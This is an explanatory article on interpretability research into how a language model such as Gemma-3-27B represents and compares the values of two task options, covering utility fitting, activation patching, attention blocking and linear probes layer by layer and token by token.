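# Where a language model compares the values of its options: evidence by layer and token position

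## How a choice between two options passes through a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. When a message describes two options and asks for one of them, the model's continuation names a choice. Over many such messages, the model chooses some options in nearly every comparison and others almost never. Researchers call this pattern the model's preferences. To produce it, the network has to carry some information about how good each option is and combine the information about both options before it names one. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have recently tried to find out at which words of the message these steps happen, and how deep in the stack of operations that the network applies to each word.

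The most direct evidence comes from Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model made by Google. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examines this model for what it calls evaluative representations, internal states that encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context. It contrasts these with descriptive representations, such as a representation of an ice cream as cold rather than as good. Finding an evaluative representation does not show where the model makes the choice. The value encoded at the words describing an option might drive the decision, or it might be a by-product, with the decision computed later, near the point where the reply begins.

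### Tokens, layers and logits

The network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the text so far, it keeps a vector, a list of numbers (5,376 of them in Gemma-3-27B). The vector starts as a fixed entry looked up in a table and then passes through a stack of layers, 62 in this model. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total at a token's position is called its residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this term throughout its account of the architecture.

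A layer makes its additions in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms what the position holds. The attention block consists of several heads working side by side. What one head in layer l adds at position i is, in essence,

Σ (over all j ≤ i) a(i, j) · x(j, l − 1) · W

where x(j, l − 1) is the residual stream at position j after the previous layer, W is a matrix fixed in training, and the weights a(i, j), which sum to one, set how much position i takes from position j. The head computes those weights afresh for every text.

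In causal attention, the condition j ≤ i means that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The index l − 1 is just as important for questions of location, because it means that information also moves only upward through the layers. If layer 30 writes something at one position, later positions can read it only from layer 31 onward. A result at a position before the answer can't affect the answer if the network finishes computing it in too high a layer.

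After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last token position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If only two answers are possible, their probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits. For example, if "A" scores 2 points above "B", the model picks A with probability e² / (1 + e²), or about 88%. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers added, and the logits are a linear function of it, apart from a normalisation step, so researchers can work out how much each layer or head contributed directly to the difference.

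Most current models share this design. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In Gemma 3, however, five of every six layers use local attention, which reaches back only a limited distance, and the sixth uses global attention, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the local window for text as 1,024 tokens. Two one-sentence options fit easily within that window, but if the second option runs to several pages, a position near the answer can reach the first option directly only in the global layers.

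### One prompt, position by position

An earlier post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the template for the choices. The template begins by instructing the model to choose one of two tasks, complete it, and begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The two tasks come next, each after its own label, "Task A:" or "Task B:". In the example used here, Task A is "State three tips for staying organized" and Task B is "Write a scene for a romantic comedy", both from the pool of Gilg and colleagues.

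The prompt continues after the last word of Task B, where the user's message ends. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, the remaining tokens are a special end-of-turn token, a newline, a token that opens a new turn, the word "model" as a role marker, and a final newline. The model starts generating after that newline.

| Position | Text available at that position | What its residual stream could hold |
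|---|---|---|
| First option | Instruction, Task A up to the current word | Content of A, value of A |
| Label "Task B:" | Instruction, all of Task A | A summary of A |
| Second option | All of Task A, Task B up to the current word | Content and value of B, a comparison with A |
| End-of-turn token | The whole message | Both values, a finished choice |
| Role marker, final newline | The same, plus fixed template text | The same |
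| Generated word "Task" | The same, plus one word of the reply | The letter about to appear |

The reply begins with "Task" whichever option wins, so the output at the final newline does not yet name a choice. The network appends "Task" to the text and runs that token through all 62 layers, and only the logits at this new position separate "A" from "B". This puts the answer position one token past the end of the prompt. If a prompt asks for a bare letter, the answer position is the final newline. In both cases, the vectors at earlier positions stay the same, and each layer at the answer position can read from them. The network can therefore store a decision at the end-of-turn token and retrieve it later, or it can decide only at "Task".

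The template also puts no text between the last word of Task B and the end-of-turn token. The network therefore has the complete content of both tasks by the final word or full stop of Task B, and the end-of-turn token adds only the fact that the message is over.

### What causal attention rules out

The vectors at the first option's tokens cannot hold a comparison with the second option, because each vector depends only on tokens at or before its own position. This is true before the first layer, where each vector depends only on the token at its position. Each layer then builds the vector at position i from the previous layer's vectors at positions j ≤ i. If those vectors depend only on tokens at or before their own positions, the new vector depends only on tokens up to i, so the same holds at every layer.

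In the running example, this means that replacing the romantic comedy with a proof in number theory, or with an appeal for help in a bribery scheme, does not change any vector at the words "State three tips for staying organized" in any of the 62 layers. The restriction is exact and does not depend on the model's training.

At those tokens, the network can already process the first task as a candidate in a coming choice rather than as an order, because the instruction precedes both options. It can also represent that the task is in the first slot under the label "A", and rate it on some general scale as good or poor compared with the tasks it usually receives. It cannot represent that this task is better than the one that follows.

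The second option's vectors can reflect the first option, so its tokens are the earliest place where a comparison could form, though nothing in the architecture makes the network compare there. When researchers swap the tasks, the romantic comedy moves from the second position, where its vectors could reflect the other task, to the first, where they could not. The swapped prompt's internal states are therefore not just the original's in a different order.

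### From many choices to one number per option

To look for value inside a network, researchers first need a measure of value from outside it. The usual one comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who showed models pairs of outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot", asked for a bare "A" or "B", and fitted a number to each outcome so that the numbers account for the choices. That number is the outcome's utility. The fit uses a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of an option as a noisy quantity: on each occasion the worth of option A is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μA and variance σA², and the option with the higher draw wins. It follows that

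P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The post on Gemma uses the simpler form P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB), which amounts to fixing the combined variance at one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model picks the romantic comedy over the organising tips in 76% of trials, and the tips over a request for help with bribery in 90%. Since Φ(0.71) is about 0.76 and Φ(1.28) is about 0.90, the comedy's utility must be 0.71 above that of the tips, and the tips' utility 1.28 above that of the bribery request. If the bribery request is set at 0, the tips are at 1.28 and the comedy is at 1.99. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to all three would change no prediction. The model should then choose the comedy over the bribery request with probability Φ(1.99), or about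 98%. If it did so only 80% of the time, no three utilities could match all three frequencies, and the fitting procedure would pick the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. A good fit is therefore a finding about the model, because arbitrary choices would not produce one.

Real choices fit rather well. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. In the largest models, cycles, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, occurred less than 1% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits of the same kind predicted more than 85% of held-out choices.

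Gilg and colleagues fitted Gemma's utilities for 6,000 tasks, drawn from sources that included real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Because 6,000 tasks make about 18 million pairs, far too many to run, the researchers chose pairs with a rule taken from Mazeika and colleagues. The rule, described in the earlier post, favours pairs whose current estimates are close and tasks with few comparisons so far. About 15 comparisons per task were enough for repeat runs to correlate with the original at 0.94. A task's utility depends somewhat on which other tasks are included. When Gilg and colleagues left out one source of tasks at a time and refitted, the new utilities correlated with the old at between 0.93 and 0.99.

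A utility fitted to a model's choices in one format may not predict what the model does in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this by telling a model that a sponsor will fund a given outcome if the model's work wins a competition. As its title indicates, the model's preferences did not become incentives. A good fit also does not show that the network contains a utility for each option, because a network that chose between options in some other way would yield the same utilities if its choices were consistent.

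The order of the options can also affect the choice. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Anyone who tested the $3,000 pair in only one order would have recorded a firm preference that didn't exist. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and across a wide range of models this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

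Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" in both orders is a learned way of expressing indifference. The data seem equally compatible with a simpler explanation, a constant bias towards one slot that decides the choice whenever the options are close in value. If the car's utility is 0.2 higher and the bias adds 1.0 to whichever option comes first, the car wins 88% of the time when it comes first, Φ(1.2), and 21% when it comes second, Φ(−0.8). The average is 55%, close to the 58% that the utility gap alone would give. On either reading, the network has a slot preference as well as a valuation of the options, and an experiment that uses only one order cannot separate the two. When measuring utilities, Gilg and colleagues assigned each pair to one order at random, which cancels the slot preference across the whole pool but not within any single pair.

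### Three accounts of where the comparison happens

One account is that the model stores each option's value at that option's tokens and compares the values later. The words of the romantic comedy task and of the organising tips would each carry something like their task's utility. At a later position, perhaps the end-of-turn token or the generated "Task", the model would collect both values through attention and favour the option with the higher one. Work on exam-style questions shows that such storage is at least feasible. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading only the activations at the line break after each answer option, can pick out the option that the model will select.

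Probe readings need careful interpretation in studies of preference, because a probe can predict a choice from the value of one option alone. Suppose task utilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the first option has utility 2. It will be chosen over a randomly drawn second option with probability Φ(2/√2), about 92%. A probe on the first option's tokens could therefore predict the choice very well, even though causal attention prevents those tokens from containing any comparison with the second option.

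On the second account, the comparison forms while the network is still processing the second option. The vectors at Task B's tokens would then represent how Task B compares with Task A, for example that it is better, perhaps alongside Task B's own value. The end-of-turn token would only receive the result. If this account is right, the comparison should appear at the tokens of whichever option comes second, whether that is the romantic comedy or the organising tips, and the vectors there should change when an experimenter alters only the first option. Such a change would not be proof, since those vectors could also simply store the first option's content.

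The remaining possibility is that the option tokens hold only content, and the network computes value near the answer. The tokens of Task B would record that it is a short, comic, harmless piece of fiction. A later position would gather those facts, and the layers above would turn them into a valuation and a choice. A probe could still predict value from the option tokens, because content predicts value. For example, a probe that had only learned to recognise harmful requests would rank many pairs correctly. Reading activations therefore cannot distinguish this account from the one in which option tokens store values. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes, for instance by activation patching, which copies the internal state of one run into another.

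The accounts can also be combined. A network might represent each option's content at that option's tokens in lower layers and its value at the same tokens in higher layers, then compare the two values at the end-of-turn token. It might also compute each value twice, once at the option and again near the answer, with only one copy affecting the letter it outputs.

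## How patching can tell a stored value from a finished comparison

In activation patching, researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient) and check whether the recipient's choice changes. The method was developed on smaller models and simpler questions than those considered here. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares variants of the method experimentally, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice on which conclusions the results support.

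### The procedure

Suppose the recipient prompt offers the organising tips as Task A and the romantic comedy as Task B, and the donor prompt swaps them. A single patch then works as follows.

1. Run the donor prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one position, say layer 30 at the end-of-turn token.
2. Run the recipient prompt without interference and record the logits for "A" and "B" at the answer position.
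3. Run the recipient prompt again, overwrite its layer-30 vector at the end-of-turn token with the saved one, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the logits from the two recipient runs.

Researchers repeat this for every layer and position of interest, over many pairs of prompts. As a basic check, a patch that changes nothing must reproduce the unpatched output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative instructions backfire, reports running this check.

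The overwrite does not change earlier positions or lower layers. From layer 31 onward, the model computes later positions, including the generated word "Task", from a mixed state in which the end-of-turn token comes from one prompt and the option tokens come from the other.

Setting the vector to zero instead would remove everything it holds. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", the activations carry the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a location. A donor that reads "The Louvre is in" differs only in the landmark, so any effect of the patch must come from that difference. The order-swapped donor works the same way, because it has the same instruction, labels and two tasks as the recipient.

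### Two measures of the effect

The flip rate is the share of recipient runs whose choice changes after the patch. The normalised score also registers a patch that moves the logits without changing the choice:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the logit difference in the donor run, "corrupted" is the difference in the unpatched recipient run, and "patched" is the difference in the patched recipient run. The names come from experiments in which one prompt is a corrupted version of the other. Neither prompt is corrupted in an order swap, but the arithmetic is the same. If the donor run favours "A" by 2.0 logits, the recipient run favours "B" by 1.5, and the patched run favours "A" by 1.2, the score is (1.2 + 1.5) / (2.0 + 1.5), or 0.77. The patch has carried over about three quarters of the difference between the runs and flipped the choice from "B" to "A".

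A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the recipient now matches the donor. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* reports some scores above 1 and treats them as overshoot, where the patched run favours the donor's answer more strongly than the donor did. The score becomes unstable if the donor and the unpatched recipient favour the same letter by similar margins, because the denominator is then close to zero. This would happen on every pair with a model that always picks the first slot.

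Reporting both measures is useful because a patch that moves the difference from −1.5 to −0.2 scores 0.37 without changing any choices, and counting only flips would miss this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work for this reason, and trust the logit difference most.

They also warn that a patch that only disrupts the comparison can look successful. If it gave the two letters equal logits, the score in the example would be 1.5 / 3.5, or 0.43, and about half of the recipients would flip by chance. One control is to use a donor that picks the same slot as the recipient, since any flips it causes probably come from disruption. Another is to look at the two logits separately, because a patch can move the difference towards "A" just by lowering the logit of "B".

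### The order swap as a truth table

The recipient prompt lists option x and then option y, and the donor prompt lists them in the reverse order. "A" labels the first option in both prompts. If the end-of-turn token holds a finished choice, the network could store it as a slot code ("the second one") or as an identity code ("the romantic comedy"). After the patch, the model would apply the donor's code to the recipient's list.

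| Behaviour without a patch | Recipient (x, y) picks | Donor (y, x) picks | Donor's slot code gives | Donor's identity code gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers x in both orders | x, first slot | x, second slot | y: flip | x: no flip |
| Prefers y in both orders | y, second slot | y, first slot | x: flip | y: no flip |
| Always picks the first slot | x | y | x: no flip | y: flip |
| Always picks the second slot | y | x | y: no flip | x: flip |

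If the model prefers x in both orders, it chooses the first slot in the recipient and the second slot in the donor. Transplanting the donor's slot code therefore flips the recipient's choice to y, which is in its second slot. Transplanting the donor's identity code has no effect, because the model chooses x in both runs. If the model always picks the first slot, the predictions reverse. Transplanting the slot code has no effect, because it is "first" in both runs, but transplanting the identity code shifts the recipient's choice from x toward y, the option the model chose in the donor.

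The same flip rate can therefore mean different things. Suppose the model has a stable preference on 80% of pairs and follows the slot on the other 20%. A perfect transplant of a slot code would flip 80% of choices, and a perfect transplant of an identity code would flip 20%. Neither effect would be weak or partial. To avoid this confusion, researchers can sort pairs by their unpatched behaviour or count how often the patched run gives the answer expected from a particular code.

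That count is a simple case of interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well a network's outputs match those of a simplified causal model when researchers intervene on both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, points out that the measure requires different variables in the simplified model to occupy separate activations in the network. Real networks may not meet this requirement. For example, a single end-of-turn vector could hold a slot code and an identity code in overlapping units, and copying the vector would transfer both.

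Even a clean flip does not prove that the comparison was finished in the donor. The donor's end-of-turn token might hold a separate value for each slot, 1.99 for the first (the comedy) and 1.28 for the second (the tips). In the recipient, those values would favour the first slot, where the tips now are, and flip the choice just as a finished slot code would. This is plausible. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes that patching works in general by changing which content ("filler") goes with which place ("role"). Patches built from an estimate of these pairings had nearly the same effect as ordinary patches across layers and 14 token positions in OLMo-2-13B. To tell a finished comparison from a pair of uncompared values, researchers have to change one option and hold the other fixed.

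### Changing the options or their labels

Replacing both options in the donor prompt helps separate a slot code from an identity code. For example, the donor might offer a maths problem and a recipe, neither of which the recipient offers, and choose the maths problem from the first slot. A slot code would still move the recipient towards its own first option, but an identity code for the maths problem would match neither of the recipient's options. If patching still flips the choice, the cause must be a slot code, values tied to slots, a code for the letter, or disruption from the patch.

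Renaming the labels helps test whether a transplant carries the answer's letter. If the donor's tasks are labelled "Task 1" and "Task 2" while the recipient's are still labelled "A" and "B", a stored instruction to write a particular symbol no longer fits, but a code for the slot or the task still does. Gilg and colleagues made both changes at Gemma's end-of-turn token, where transplants flip many choices.

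Replacing one option changes what the other is compared with but leaves the other's text the same. This change is the most useful for telling whether the second option's tokens hold a value or a comparison.

The choice of which words to change can affect what a patching experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers changed only the second "John", most variants of patching detected at most one of the three heads. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant detected all three, because the two changes trace different information through the model. A preference study that uses only order swaps may miss parts of the mechanism in the same way.

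### What the three accounts predict

The three accounts from the previous section will be called "stored values" (the option tokens hold values for a later comparison), "early comparison" (the second option's tokens already hold the result of the comparison) and "late valuation" (the network evaluates the options only near the answer).

The three tasks from that section, with their illustrative utilities, can directly test early comparison. The recipient prompt lists the bribery request (0) and then the tips (1.28), and the model picks the tips. The donor prompt lists the comedy (1.99) and then the tips, and the model picks the comedy. Both prompts describe the tips in the same words. The patch copies only the vectors at the tips' tokens from donor to recipient. If those tokens store the value of the tips, the patch replaces 1.28 with 1.28 and the model still picks the tips. If they store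 a finished comparison, the patch copies over the result that the second option is worse, and the model switches to the bribery request.

A flip in this test would be strong but not conclusive evidence for early comparison. The tips' tokens in the donor could also carry a copy of the comedy's value for a later position to use. Or the tips could look less attractive after a better option, which would lower their stored value. Varying the recipient's first option would help test this last possibility, because a slightly lowered value should flip only close choices, while a finished comparison should also flip lopsided ones.

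The table gives the predictions for three patches. The patch at the first option uses a donor prompt with a better task in that slot. The patch at the second option uses a donor with the same second task but a different first one, as in the test above. The patch at the end-of-turn token uses a donor with the same two tasks in swapped order, where the model has a stable preference between them.

| Patched position | Layers | Stored values | Early comparison | Late valuation |
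|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Early | Flip | Flip | Flip |
| First option | Middle | Flip | Flip until the second option's tokens have read it | Flip |
| First option | Late | No change | No change | No change |
| Second option | Early | No change | No change | No change |
| Second option | Middle | No change | Flip | No change |
| Second option | Late | No change | No change | No change |
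| End-of-turn token | Early | No change | No change | No change |
| End-of-turn token | Middle | Flip if the values meet here | Flip once the result arrives | Flip if valuation happens here |
| End-of-turn token | Late | No change | No change | No change |

"Early" here means before a position has gathered the relevant information, "middle" means while later positions can still read it, and "late" means after the last read. The layers for each stage can differ between positions and can be found only by experiment. The first option is a special case at early layers because its tokens already hold their own text, so pasting in another task there has nearly the same effect as rewriting the prompt.

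Most rows do not separate the three accounts. A flip at the end-of-turn token is compatible with all of them, as is a failure to flip at late layers. Patching the second option at middle layers gives the clearest contrast, but it only separates early comparison from the other two accounts. No row distinguishes stored values from late valuation, because copying a whole vector copies an option's content along with any value the network has assigned to it.

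To separate value from content, the donor would need the same content with a different value. An instruction placed before the options could provide this. Gilg and colleagues shifted Gemma's preferences with statements such as "you adore cheese". The donor could include that sentence and the recipient omit it, with the same cheese recipe task in both. Copying the vectors at the task's words should then increase the recipient's preference for the task if those vectors store its value. If they hold only content, copying them should have no effect, unless they also carry a trace of the instruction itself. The other option is to copy a single value direction instead of the whole vector, which has its own problems.

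Earlier work on retrieving facts from a text found a similar division into early, middle and late layers. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched the last token position in 18 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a short story and a question about it, such as which city it is set in. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 changed nothing. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the recipient answer the donor's question from the recipient's own story. For example, if the donor's question was about the city and the recipient's story was set in Paris, the output was "Paris". The patched state at these layers therefore held a request that the network had not yet carried out. Patches after layer 27 made the recipient give the donor's answer. The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task.

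A preference prompt could have a similar stage, in which the answer position holds something like "name the better option" but does not yet hold information about the values. An order swap would not reveal this stage, because the donor and recipient would hold the same request. The late stage also differs, because Variengien and Winsor patched the position that produces the output, where a late patch determines the answer. The end-of-turn token in Gemma's template comes several tokens before the output, so the effect of a late patch there has to reach the answer position through attention.

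### Why an effect can vanish while the information remains

If the answer position has taken what it needs from the end-of-turn token by layer 34, patching that token at layer 35 won't change the answer, because the answer position already holds the recipient's original information and doesn't read from the token again. The end-of-turn vector may still carry the choice through the remaining layers, since each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what was there. Both happen in Gemma, where end-of-turn patches lose their effect at layer 35 but probes read preferences from the same token well beyond it.

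The upper edge of an effective range therefore marks when the reading has finished, but the reading could have begun anywhere in the range. The lower edge is equally easy to misread. A patch at layer 20 may have no effect because the position has not received the choice yet. The position then receives the original choice from the recipient's own option tokens in later layers.

Attention heads can also read a position at several layers. If one head reads the end-of-turn token at layer 22 and another at layer 32, a patch at layer 27 reaches only the later head. The answer position then receives conflicting information, and the choice may or may not flip. Some researchers copy a position's state at every layer, so that every later read gets the donor's state. This gives a better estimate of the position's total effect but doesn't show at which layers the reads happen.

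Patching several layers together can also exaggerate how localised an effect is. Zhang and Nanda compared joint patches of neighbouring feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the single-layer effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patches had peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. They recommend starting with single layers and attributing a window's result to the whole window.

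### Blocking attention between positions

Patching can show that the state at a position affects the choice, but not which later position reads that state. Researchers can find that out by blocking attention: in chosen layers, they set the weights a(i, j) from one group of positions to another to zero and rescale the remaining weights so that they still sum to one.

Blocking attention in two ways would be especially informative here. The first intervention stops the second option's tokens from attending to the first option. If the network compares the options at the second option's tokens, it should lose its preference or fall back on a slot bias. If it stores the values separately, its choices should stay much the same. The second intervention lets the second option's tokens attend to the first option but stops every position after the options from doing so. A network that compares early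 should be unaffected, because the result is already at the second option, while one that compares later should lose access to the first option's value. Applying each intervention to a few layers at a time would show in which layers the information moves.

However, information can also travel indirectly. In Gemma's template, the generated "Task" can get information from the end-of-turn token directly, or through the role marker or a newline that has already attended to it. Cutting only the direct link may therefore leave the choice intact even if the end-of-turn token matters a great deal. Blocking also makes the attention heads redistribute their weight over the remaining tokens, which is unusual for them. Path patching is more selective. As Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the researcher lets a patch affect only one chosen downstream component, so the experiment tests a single connection.

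### Options of unequal length and mismatched states

Copying an option's tokens requires each token to have a counterpart in the other prompt. Zhang and Nanda meet this condition by replacing words with related words of the same token length. That is rarely possible with real tasks, which may run from one line to several paragraphs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers), copies only the positions that both sequences share, counted from the start. This works poorly for options in a list because it cuts off the end of the longer option, where the network has processed the whole task, and misaligns everything that follows.

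*When Models Decide and When They Bind* avoids the difficulty by patching the line break after each option, which occurs once however long the option is. The researchers can then match line breaks by the option's content or by its label, which tests different hypotheses. The end-of-turn token also occurs once per user message, and swapping the order of the options leaves that token's position almost unchanged because both prompts contain the same text.

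A patch can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Older studies often created the altered prompt by adding random noise to some words. Zhang and Nanda found that this disturbed more than the information of interest. On ordinary sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy names placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the correct name when the altered prompt was an ordinary sentence, but only about halfway when it contained noise. For the same reason, *reward-lens* reserves setting activations to zero for cases without a contrasting pair.

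Ordinary prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Pasting the comedy's vector over the tips' vector still surrounds it with vectors from a different text. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* reports one set-up in Llama-3.2-3B where replacing the whole vector scored 0.18 and replacing a single direction scored 0.75, presumably because the whole vector didn't fit with those around it. A weak effect can therefore mean that the patch replaced too much of the vector.

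### What a failed patch can mean

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, denoising and noising. Denoising copies a state from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it, which tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies the other way, which tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. The two can give different results when more than one component is involved. If a network needs two components together, restoring one has no effect, but breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one works, but breaking one has no effect. *reward-lens* offers both as separate modes. Noising, the default, is for finding which components must stay intact, and denoising is for finding which ones can flip the preference alone.

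Order swaps don't separate the two directions, because both runs contain a normal choice. A patch that flips the choice installs the donor's choice and removes the recipient's at the same time. The flip shows that the transplanted state is sufficient to override the rest of the recipient, but the network might still work without that state. Gemma could store its choice at both the end-of-turn token and the role marker. Patching one would then leave a valid copy of the old choice at the other, so we would have to patch both to measure how much depends on them.

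Showing that a patch is sufficient to flip the choice also provides little evidence about where the network compared the values. A vector at layer 30 contains the results of everything the donor run computed for that position in the layers below. If the network had finished the comparison at the second option's tokens by layer 25 and then copied the result to the end-of-turn token, patching the end-of-turn token at layer 30 would still flip the choice.

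A null result is weaker evidence than a flip, because later layers can hide an effect by compensating for it. Researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2, when they disable a head that copies names, other heads that normally contribute little take over part of the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that contributes 2.0 points to the logit difference would seem to contribute 0.6. This would still be visible in the logits but could easily be missed in a flip rate. Transplanting a choice from an order-swapped prompt may provoke less repair than deleting one, because the network still receives a usable signal, but this is a conjecture.

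### The dispute over patching a single direction

To test value apart from content, researchers can copy one direction v and leave the rest of the vector alone:

patched = recipient + (p_donor − p_recipient) · v

where p is how far each vector extends along v, a direction of length one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected output through a route that the network does not normally use.

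Their toy example is a network with three hidden units, whose activations for an input x are (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x, and only the third unit contributes. If the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the recipient's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as in the donor. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the patch leaves the third unchanged, so the whole change comes from the second unit, which is 0 in every normal run. An experimenter would still conclude from the matching output that this direction carries x.

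Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2, using sentences with two names. Patching along a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network, patching reduced it by 13.5%. Copying the layer's entire activation slightly increased the difference.

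Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test also rules out correct explanations. In the toy network, patching the third unit alone gives the right output of 5. Removing the "unreadable" part of that direction leaves an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the one unit that determines the output. They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where at most 4.2% of the patched runs gave the predicted answer, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The logit measure can be misleading here. If a patch lowers an answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half but the model's behaviour stays the same. Wu and colleagues also note that, in a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to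 a single pair of facts, so the direction may only return the donor's answer.

The toy calculation shows that removing the unreadable part is not a decisive test. But it does not validate the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, because copying the whole layer failed to reproduce the effect, and both groups agree that the layer has little to do with the order of the names. Both also accept a direction in the residual stream at the last token, after layer 8. It passed Makelov and colleagues' checks, and Wu and colleagues found that patching it gave the predicted answer in about 70% of runs.

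Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because everything the network computes at the last position has to pass through it. Patching the whole end-of-turn vector avoids the dispute but does not separate value from content. The residual stream is less safe for patching a value direction at an option's tokens than at the last position, because later positions may already have received information from those tokens in lower layers. Researchers who patch such a direction need to test it on pairs they did not use to find it and compare the result with a patch of the whole vector.

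## Reading value from activations, layer by layer and token by token

Patching a whole vector moves everything that the vector holds. A probe tries to read out a single quantity. Gilg and colleagues used linear probes, which estimate a task's utility as a weighted sum of the numbers in a residual stream vector:

estimated utility = w · x + b

Here x is the vector, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The weights also define a direction in activation space, the one in which the estimate rises fastest. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector.

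### Probes trained on one task at a time

Gilg and colleagues collected the vectors by giving the model each task by itself, as an ordinary request, and recording the residual stream at a token just after it (the end-of-turn token in Gemma). They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Gemma's vectors have 5,376 numbers, so without a penalty the fit could match all 4,000 training utilities exactly and still fail on new tasks. They used another 1,000 tasks to set the strength of the penalty and a final 1,000 to test the probe, with utilities from a separate round of choices.

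On tasks it had not seen, the probe's estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba. The estimates for Gemma therefore account for about three quarters of the variance in utility.

A probe could do this well just by learning that fiction is popular and harmful requests are not. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The correlation fell only to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen. The probe that estimated the utility of the romantic comedy task in this test had not been trained on any fiction.

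The earlier post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gave similar figures for Gemma (0.86 and 0.82) from 10,000 training tasks, and 0.915 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Mazeika and colleagues had already predicted utilities from the hidden states of single outcomes, and their probes were more accurate for larger models.

### Value or content

A probe could pass the test on unseen topics by reading content rather than value, because features such as "harmful" or "creative" occur in many topics. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a network that encodes a text's content as a vector. The probes on both language models beat this baseline, and by a wider margin on unseen topics.

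The earlier post used a much weaker baseline, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters that reached 0.35 on unseen topics. When a reader objected, the post's author tried the Qwen encoder, which came close to the result for Gemma before instruction tuning (0.63). Content alone therefore predicts a good deal of utility, and the case for a value representation depends on the part that content doesn't predict.

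Changing the context while keeping the task fixed gives stronger evidence. Statements such as "you adore cheese" changed both the model's choices and the probe's estimates for cheese tasks, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the task was a maths problem about cheese and the prompt praised cheese and disparaged maths, or the reverse. This makes it less likely that the probe only detected that a task mentions something the prompt praises, because the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh cheese against maths.

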